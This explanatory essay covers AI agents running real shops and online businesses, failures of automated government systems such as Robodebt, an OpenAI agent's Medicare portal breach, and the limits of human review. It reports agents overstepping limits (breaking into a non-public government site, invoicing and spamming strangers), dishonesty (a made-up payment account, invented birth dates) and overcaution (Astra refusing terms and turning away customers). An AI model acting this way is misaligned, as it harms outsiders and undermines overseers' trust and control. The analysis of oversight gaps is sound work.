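Since 2025, a few companies have given AI agents real money and real customers. In a simulation, a supplier may believe an invented price, and a customer who never gets a refund won't take legal action. The real trials are small, but the agents' mistakes reached people outside the experiment, and the published accounts often include who noticed the mistakes and how long that took.

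Andon Labs ran most of the trials. It ran an early one, an office shop called Project Vend, with Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Bottleneck Labs, which also gives agents real businesses to run, held its own shorter trials.

| Trial | Model | Length | What the agent decided | What people did | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month in 2025 | Stock, prices, replies to customers | Restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler | Lost money |
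| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Several months to December 2025 | The same, with better tools | Checked purchases, delivered goods, undid bad deals | Few weeks at a loss by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later apparently Opus 4.8 | Since April 2026 | Stock, prices, opening hours, hiring | Served in the shop, reviewed the one dismissal | Balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 |
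| Andon Café, Stockholm | Google Gemini, with a change of model after about two months | Since April 2026 | Hiring, permits, orders | Prepared and served the food | About $15,000 to suppliers and $9,000 in sales over two months |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven businesses | Seven models, including Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 | 72 hours in 2026 | Everything | Stopped two agents after complaints | $2,100 at the start, $1,740 at the end, no revenue |
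| MMM-Bench | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | 77 hours from 30 November 2026 | Everything, including the business idea | Very little, by design | $15,000 at the start, $2,742 lost |

### Mistakes that other people noticed at once

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, describes how an AI agent nicknamed Claudius ran the project's first shop, a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius researched products, set prices and took requests from Anthropic's staff through Slack, a workplace messaging service. It found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

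Customers pointed out some of Claudius's mistakes right away. One mentioned that it was charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, but Claudius kept the price. Another questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and said it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Finding the mistakes quickly did little good because the agent didn't stick to the correction.

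Customers had less reason to mention mistakes in their favour. When employees began ordering cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal, Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and sold some for less than the shop had paid. The loss showed up in the shop's net worth, which fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of the cubes.

In Project Vend's second phase, the shop's AI agents made a mistake that might never have come to light on its own. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were ready to fix the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on this phase, they cancelled the plan after another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans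 such contracts. If nobody who knew of this obscure law had been reading the conversation, the two sides would have settled the difference in price in January, and neither would have had a reason to complain.

Colleagues caught other errors in the same way. Claudius tried to recruit an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until someone told it that it had no authority to hire. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted. It then announced that a staff member, Mihir, was the new chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

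Many of these employees were trying to trick the agent. So were reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, where a later installation gave away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Few ordinary shops face customers this determined, so the trial probably exaggerates how often an agent would be fooled. But it may also understate how long the deception would last, because people who trick an agent for fun are eager to tell others, while a real fraudster would keep quiet.

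Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes trials in which seven agents each received a computer, an email address, a payment account and $300, with instructions to make as much money as they could. The agent using Qwen 3.8 offered paid checks of public software projects. When email services limited its mass mailings, it turned to invoices, because the payment company Stripe emails them directly to customers. The agent considered whether this was too aggressive, decided that it was "a legitimate sales action", and sent fifty invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to strangers who had ordered nothing. It was these recipients who noticed the problem.

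Another agent, using Grok 4.5, collected job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and sent them advertisements for a résumé service. One job seeker complained on the forum about getting roughly three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after recipients objected, and cancelled invoices worth $12,431 in total, which nobody had paid. If a few busy offices had paid, the agents would have recorded revenue, and the misconduct would have looked like success until someone checked what the payments were for.

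### What made the office shop profitable

Project Vend's first shop lost money. In the second phase, Claudius ran two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic had moved it to newer models and given it a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers and a way to collect payment before placing an order. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. A person still had to check every purchase.

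Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to research both before replying. The prices it quoted rose and the delivery times grew longer, but both were more realistic. Claudius could now catch an error before answering the customer, instead of when the supplier's bill or the late parcel arrived.

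The chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these give up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its chief executive. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses.

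Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same months, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. The customers, who were staff, were also getting tired of haggling for discounts.

### Mistakes that lasted for weeks

Andon Market is a boutique in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and the task of making a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff, sometimes after a single phone call of 5 to 15 minutes. Sometimes it told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay.

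TechFeed reports that Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring one of its workers. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. If the late arrivals were evenly spread, the third came on about the fourth shift. By then Luna had lost track of its handbook, and it recorded only six of the late arrivals. The Next Web reports that Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the contract.

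Lateness is easy to verify. A shop with cameras can confirm it within minutes, and the rule on lateness was in writing. The discovery lag was far longer than the feedback delay because nobody compared the arrivals with the rule. Even the six late arrivals that Luna recorded would have been enough for a formal warning if three of them fell within the same 30 days.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to carry out "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna first recommended a formal warning. An Andon Labs employee told it about previous warnings, and after further prompting it agreed to dismiss the worker, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A colleague of the worker confirmed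 the dismissal to Pirate Wires.

So people raised the question, in words that hinted at the answer. Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models and concluded that the most advanced would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated. But if the replays included the same prompts, they partly measured how readily a model follows a hint. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. Nobody can know, though, whether a formal warning after the fourth shift would have made dismissal unnecessary.

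(The published accounts disagree about the model. The Next Web and Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* name Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna after the shop opened.)

Forgetting also cost money at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, instructs the baristas over Slack. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, as well as 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account when placing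 new ones.

When Mona ordered bread too late, the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu, so they knew about the error that morning. But surplus gloves don't stop anyone from working. They can sit in a cupboard until somebody compares the stock with how much the café uses, which is a dull job that no customer will prompt anyone to do. Luna's over-ordering was more visible, because it bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale.

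### Losses that took months to judge

Thirteen days into running Andon Market, Luna reported in a post, *On Running a Real Business*, that revenue was growing. By August, the shop's balance had fallen by nearly $40,000, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Both can be true, because a new shop's revenue starts at zero and almost any sales make it grow. Ynetnews reports that Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's lenient management. We can't confirm that explanation from the balance alone, since a shop also spends money on stock and on preparing to open.

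Some of the shop's losses wouldn't appear in its accounts. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to accept payment. The Next Web reports that the purchase took about two weeks of emails and that the mugs arrived broken. An ordinary customer would probably have walked out, and the shop would have had no record of the lost sale.

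In Stockholm, Mona did well at tasks with quick, clear results. It arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But nobody could judge so quickly whether the café would pay for itself. The café opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. On 12 May, Landymore reported sales of $5,700 and spending of more than $16,000, under a headline about the agent driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). At that point, Andon Labs could still reasonably hope that most of the spending was the one-off cost of opening.

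After two months, the café had sold about $9,000 of food and drink and spent about $15,000 with suppliers. (The $16,000 reported in May must have included other costs.) If both sales figures count from the opening, the café took $5,700 in roughly its first month and $3,300 in its second, a drop one would expect if people had come out of curiosity. Andon Labs then changed the model. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November, most days still brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

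The answer therefore became reasonably clear only after about half a year. By then it was hard to say what the result measured, because the café had used more than one model and its sales also depended on the location, the baristas and how many people wanted to see a café run by AI.

### Why the agent that sold nothing came first

A company that compares agents can't easily wait half a year for each result. Andon Labs ran a much shorter test, Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), and published the results on 5 December 2026. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Every business got a bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting and email. It had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The agents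 weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, which ruled out the methods that had caused the complaints in Bottleneck Labs' trial.

The table below totals the 15 results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page, with revenue from Faisal. The last row shows a hypothetical owner who left the money in the bank.

| | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
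| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |
| An owner who did nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so the model that sold nothing came first. An owner who did nothing would have ranked above all three. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable sold a few products, including printed funeral programmes and the energy-code reports that builders need for permits, but it spent heavily on advertising.

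Three days is too short for most investments to pay off. Suppose a business costs $400 to set up and advertise, then makes $20 a day. After three days, the owner is $340 worse off than if they had done nothing. They break even on day 20, and by day 100 they are $1,600 ahead. If a business costs C to start and then makes r a day, doing nothing looks better in any trial shorter than C/r days. An agent that has learned to do well in short trials may therefore avoid the spending that a long-lived business needs.

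Fable would not necessarily have won a longer contest. Its five businesses lost $1,013 on revenue of $698, so they must have spent about $1,711. All of its sales came through Google's advertising, and 1.7% of the people who clicked an ad bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same prices and spending, revenue would have been about $1,642, still slightly less than the businesses spent. The outcome of a longer contest would depend on how much of that spending was one-off and how many customers came back.

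Astra may have been right that spending more would only have increased its losses. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs, Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. An agent that barely tries to sell also collects little evidence that could prove such a conclusion wrong.

The trial was also too short to reveal some possible mistakes. A builder who bought one of Fable's reports might learn that it was wrong only when the building department examined the permit application, perhaps weeks later. Fable refused to give a false birth date, but Neon twice entered invented ones on sign-up forms. Neon also promised customers things it didn't yet have. The consequences of Neon's actions could take even longer to appear.

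The ranking is uncertain because each model ran only five businesses. The funeral programmes business accounts for half of Fable's total loss, although it also brought in the most revenue. The gap between Astra's average and Fable's is only about 1.3 times its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, so another week could easily have reversed the order. The period before Christmas also favours some products over others.

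The losses also exclude the cost of computing, which can be larger than all other costs. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, the agents spent about $360 on real transactions and about $2,800 on running the models. The model costs were roughly $400 per agent, more than the $300 each had to trade with. Most of the agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. An earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, started with an existing phone app that had 61 users. After 24 hours the agent had gained five users and no new revenue, and its cash had fallen from $350 to $250.50.

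### How much the agents have improved

The office machines show the clearest progress. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven at AI companies and similar businesses, and their sales totaled more than $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that they made no meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in to help. By December, Anthropic's machines seldom lost money. Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that the machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year humans probably couldn't do much better.

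No person ran a comparable machine alongside the AI's, and Petersson's company benefits when people believe that AI can run a business. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for the company behind it. A story about 3,000 rubber gloves attracts as much attention as a profit would, so the company's interest doesn't push the results in one direction. But that interest may affect which stories the company tells and how much human help it mentions. Luna told Sherwood News that it was the shop's de facto chief executive but that a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs helps with certain things.

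The trials also differ too much to measure progress from one model to the next. Those that lasted for months began with models that are now several releases old, while the newest models had only 77 hours. Seven agents made no sales in Bottleneck Labs' trial and 15 businesses made 12 sales in total in MMM-Bench, but the rules and starting money were different. GPT-6 Astra did well with a simulated vending machine, but its successor sold nothing in MMM-Bench, where it had three days instead of a year and had to come up with the business first.

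A fair comparison with people would give human managers the same $1,000, rules and week. Many of them might lose money too. The 4% sales rate quoted for human businesses isn't a fair benchmark, because it includes firms that have had years to improve their websites and earn customers' trust, while the agents' websites were three days old.

According to Faisal, Andon Labs concludes that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The office machines support the claim that agents are improving, but they are weaker evidence of how well agents work alone. The machines sold to people in the same building, and at Anthropic an employee checked every purchase before the agent's money was spent.

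## How long mistakes stayed hidden in automated administration

Public bodies automated decisions about debt and fraud long before AI agents existed. When some of these systems failed, inquiries with access to emails and sworn testimony worked out who had known about the mistakes and when. Three well-documented examples are Robodebt, which the Australian government used to reclaim welfare payments, MiDAS, which decided unemployment claims in Michigan, and Horizon, the accounting software used in British post offices.

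| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Pilots in 2015, online in 2016 | October 2013 | 1999 |
| First warnings | Government lawyers in late 2014 | Successful appeals; local news reports by 2015 | Postmasters' complaints from the early 2000s; press reports from 2009 |
| End of the practice | November 2019 | August 2015 | Last wrongful convictions in 2015 |
| Official finding of fault | Solicitor-General's advice, September 2019 | State review, December 2016 | High Court judgment, December 2019 |
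| People affected | More than 400,000 | At least 20,000 wrongly accused | About 1,000 wrongly convicted, about 10,000 eligible for redress |
| Error rate | Unknown | 93% in one review, 47.5% in another | Unknown |
| Redress | Debts cancelled, A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 | $20.8 million in refunds from 2017, $20 million settlement in 2022 | More than £1 billion by mid-2025 |

### A year's income spread over 26 fortnights

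An Australian's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office had records only of what each employer had paid them over a longer period, often the whole tax year. For years, the Department of Human Services treated a mismatch between its own records and the tax office's as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for exact payments.

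Robodebt removed most of this work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, explained the method in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints:

1. Take the income that the employer reported to the tax office.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer gave.
3. Ask the person to go online and explain any difference from what they had declared.
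4. If they don't reply, or can't explain it, treat the average as their real income in each fortnight.
5. Calculate how much benefit they would have received on that income, and demand the rest back, with a possible 10% penalty.

Suppose someone is out of work from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. In January they stop claiming and start a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. They declare everything correctly. By June they have earned A$26,000, and the employer reports that sum for the year without giving exact dates.

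Dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000, the person would have lost A$450 of the A$500 benefit. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. With the penalty, the bill is A$6,435, although the person owes nothing. The errors don't cancel out over the year, because the person claimed no benefit in the 13 fortnights when the average understated their income.

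The method is reliable only for people with steady pay. In Austaxpolicy, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Each of these debts could be checked against payslips showing what the person had earned. Officers had previously done this checking themselves, but under Robodebt the department left it to the people it said owed money. It asked them about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

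### Robodebt's first warning came before its first debt

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser added in a note that the debts might be wrong. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. It said that no new legislation was needed and, falsely, that income would be assessed in the same way as before. The committee approved it.

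By the end of 2016, the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

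Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017, and recalled in the ANU Reporter thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, almost five years after the first legal warning and two months after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging broke the law.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each.

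### A similar calculation in Michigan

MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, decided whether people were entitled to unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Local television reporters at FOX 17 (2016) spent a year covering innocent people the state had fined tens of thousands of dollars. In August 2015, after 22 months, the state unemployment agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases by itself.

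The state took longer to find out how many of the decisions were wrong. In December 2016, it reported that 93% of those it had reviewed so far were mistaken. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had reviewed 14,454 of another 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872 of those reviewed, or 47.5%. The two figures seem to come from different groups of cases, so neither is an error rate for the whole system.

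In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt's mistake was much the same, but with wages averaged over a year. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers didn't do, so some of the reversals may have cleared people who really had cheated. The delay in discovering the mistakes had made the truth harder to establish in some cases than it would have been two or three years earlier.

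In August 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review of fraud determination cases and began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### Losses that existed only in the software

Postmasters run their own branches under contract with the Post Office, and the contract could make them pay for money missing from the branch. Horizon, software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, calculated how much money the branch should have. If a fault made that amount £2,000 too high, the branch appeared to have lost £2,000.

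The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that whenever the Post Office used Horizon's figures to hold postmasters liable for losses, it asserted that the losses were real and the data completely reliable. The Independent reports that about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The inquiry heard from 59 people who had contemplated suicide because of how they were treated.

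A postmaster could see that the accounts were short, but couldn't easily tell whether the cause was a thief, a miscount or the software. Staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office were best placed to find out. The BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal* reports that the inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office staff "knew, or at the very least should have known" that the version of the software in use until 2010 could make errors. He was also satisfied that employees of both organisations knew about faults in the version that followed.

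The three systems had different kinds of delay. A fault in Horizon could be hard to see at first. In Michigan, people knew they hadn't cheated, but many didn't know what the state had accused them of or how to challenge it. Robodebt's central fault was visible to a lawyer who read the proposal, and to anyone who compared a demand with their payslips. Better detection would have helped the first postmasters but done little about Robodebt, where the false debts kept growing for years after people had found the mistake.

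### Why warnings did not count as feedback

All three organisations steadily received complaints from people who knew something was wrong, but the way they handled the complaints kept this knowledge from changing the system.

When people did not respond to a Robodebt letter, the system averaged their income and billed them anyway. The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people sent a letter made contact. The other 60% might have moved house, misunderstood the letter or assumed that their dealings with the department were over, but the system treated them the same as people who had cheated. Staff also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. This saved money on phone calls but removed one way for the department to learn about mistakes. Some people who did reply confirmed that the employer and the yearly total were correct,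 with no warning that the department would average the total and bill them.

Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency had failed to give proper notice to people it accused of fraud, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

People who appealed could have their own debts cancelled without changing how other people's debts were calculated. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging while the Robodebt scheme continued. The royal commission recommended that the government set up a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, publish important first-instance decisions,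 and give frontline staff a better way to report what they see.

This way of handling complaints wasted their most useful information. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 demands and 500 are wrong. One in ten of the wrongly billed people appeals, and all 50 win. Ten people who do owe the money also appeal, and lose. If the agency divides the cancelled debts by all its demands, it gets an error rate of 5%. If it looks only at the appeals, it gets 83%. It can't work out the true rate, 50%, from either figure. The 92% error rate that Open Minds reports for MiDAS comes from appeals, so it can't be applied to everyone the system accused.

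Complaints are much better at showing what is going wrong than how often it happens. All 50 successful appeals might describe the same averaging mistake, but because a fixed rule treats everyone alike, even one would be enough to show that the rule needed checking. To find out how often the mistake happened, an agency could then inspect a random sample of the demands, including unchallenged ones.

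The Australian government's measure of success gave officials little reason to look for false debts. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Money recovered was a proxy for finding real overpayments, but a false debt that someone paid raised the total as much as a real one. A wrong demand therefore looked like a success unless the person fought it.

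Postmasters' payments could also seem to confirm that the system was right. When a postmaster used savings to cover a false shortfall, the accounts balanced. An official who already trusted Horizon could take this as proof that the money had been missing, much as the New York physician took each new typhoid case as proof of skill. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* acknowledges that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

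### Recent mistakes with AI

In 2025, mistakes in an Australian government report came to light within weeks because an outsider had the knowledge and motive to object. The government had bought the report, which covered automated welfare penalties, from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000, and published it in July. In August, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also attributed an invented quotation to a court ruling about Robodebt. In October, Deloitte supplied a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an AI model, and agreed to repay part of the fee.

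Checking whether a cited book exists is easy and takes a few minutes. The mistakes lasted for weeks because neither Deloitte nor the department had checked every reference. Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its recommendations, a claim that is much harder to verify.

Also in July, Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, an AI system that answers calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. The staff about to lose their jobs could see the mistake, and the union let them object together. If they had left one at a time, the bank might have discovered the mistake only when queues grew longer.

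Some newer systems give people less chance to object. WISeR, an American pilot programme that began in January 2026, uses AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, should approve certain treatments in advance. The companies that run it earn a share of the money saved by refusing treatments. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that patients have complained of delays and more refusals. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue the government in March for information about the programme.

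These complaints don't show how many refusals are wrong. But the payment scheme has the same weakness as Robodebt's savings target, because a wrongful refusal that nobody appeals saves as much money as a correct one. If a patient gets worse months later, it may also be hard to tell whether the refused treatment would have helped.

### The Medicare breach: discovery and disclosure

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had trouble finding the figures, discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics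 service and searched its files and source code for them. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
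| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

The breach went undiscovered for at most 54 days. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about it but Services Australia did not. More monitoring could have shortened the first period, but OpenAI could have shortened the second just by telling the agency sooner. OpenAI eventually emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for a day and a half.

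The first disclosure also seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but the statement Gibson quotes, from later that month, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

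An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, that the company found the breach during an extensive review of cases in which its models had misbehaved. No complaint led to the discovery. The review, which OpenAI began after a separate break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July, covered billions of runs. Without it, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden much longer. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" and had again taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

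The agent's answer might not have revealed the break-in. If a grader checks only whether a spending figure is correct, an agent that breaks in to get the figure scores as well as one that finds it in a published table. To catch the break-in, someone has to look at how the agent got the answer.

### How far the older failures apply to AI agents

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, and their worst failures were decisions about policy and law. People chose to average incomes, to put the burden of proof on the accused and to ignore or conceal legal advice. A more capable computer would have sent the same wrong bills if officials had given it the same instructions.

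An AI agent might have prevented some of the harm. Robodebt's designers wanted to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, about 14 times as many a year as officers had been reviewing by hand. Officers couldn't have telephoned every employer at that rate, but agents could at least have written to them all and read the payslips that came back. A government might not have paid for this, though, because checking payslips would have found fewer debts than averaging income did, and the department had designed its letters to avoid contact with the public.

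The problems with complaint handling apply more directly to agents. Whether a formula or an agent makes the decisions, an organisation can treat silence as agreement, settle each complaint separately and count money saved as success. Replacing staff with agents may make these problems worse, because fewer people would be there to notice that many callers have the same problem.

Mistakes by agents are harder to generalise from, however. Anyone with a calculator could reproduce a Robodebt bill, and once they had shown why it was wrong, they knew that other people with uneven earnings were at risk. An agent may decide two similar cases differently, so one successful appeal is weaker evidence about the rest. The organisation using it would have to examine many more decisions to learn whether the mistake was isolated or common.

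Lawyers can also review a fixed rule before anyone uses it. Government lawyers could object to income averaging in 2014 because someone had proposed it in writing. Nobody had proposed breaking into a Medicare portal to research skin medicines, so lawyers had no plan to review.

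## The limits of checking by people and by other AI systems

Lawyers can review a fixed rule once, before anyone applies it, but people have to check an agent's work one decision at a time. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 files a day. A reviewer who spends about five minutes on each file reads 100 of them and catches 60% of the mistakes they contain. If the reviewer picks files at random, those 100 files hold 5% of the day's mistakes, so:

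share of mistakes caught = 5% × 60% = 3%

If 2% of the files are wrong, the agent makes 40 mistakes a day and the reviewer catches about one. Twenty reviewers could read every file, but they would still miss 16 mistakes a day.

The firm can do better by choosing which files to read. Suppose it ranks them with a risk score learned from past mistakes, and the 100 riskiest files contain 30% of the mistakes. The reviewer then catches 30% × 60%, or 18%, which is six times as many. The other 70% of mistakes are in files that nobody opens. They are likely to include new kinds of mistake, because the score is based on old ones. The firm can't correct this by updating the score with only the mistakes its reviewer finds, because of the selective labels problem.

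An AI system can go further and point the reviewer to a particular line. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for the American food benefit programme, using audit records that show what was wrong with each case. Review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined the scores with AI flags. This advantage held under a wide range of assumptions, but the AI system was hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged, so flags would lead to the correction of at most 64% of visible errors. The simulated system never flags errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as income from a second job that the applicant never mentioned.

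Human reviewers may catch fewer than 60% of mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, someone who checks 100 files, two of which contain a mistake, would catch about one mistake and raise about ten false alarms. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

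### When work grows faster than review

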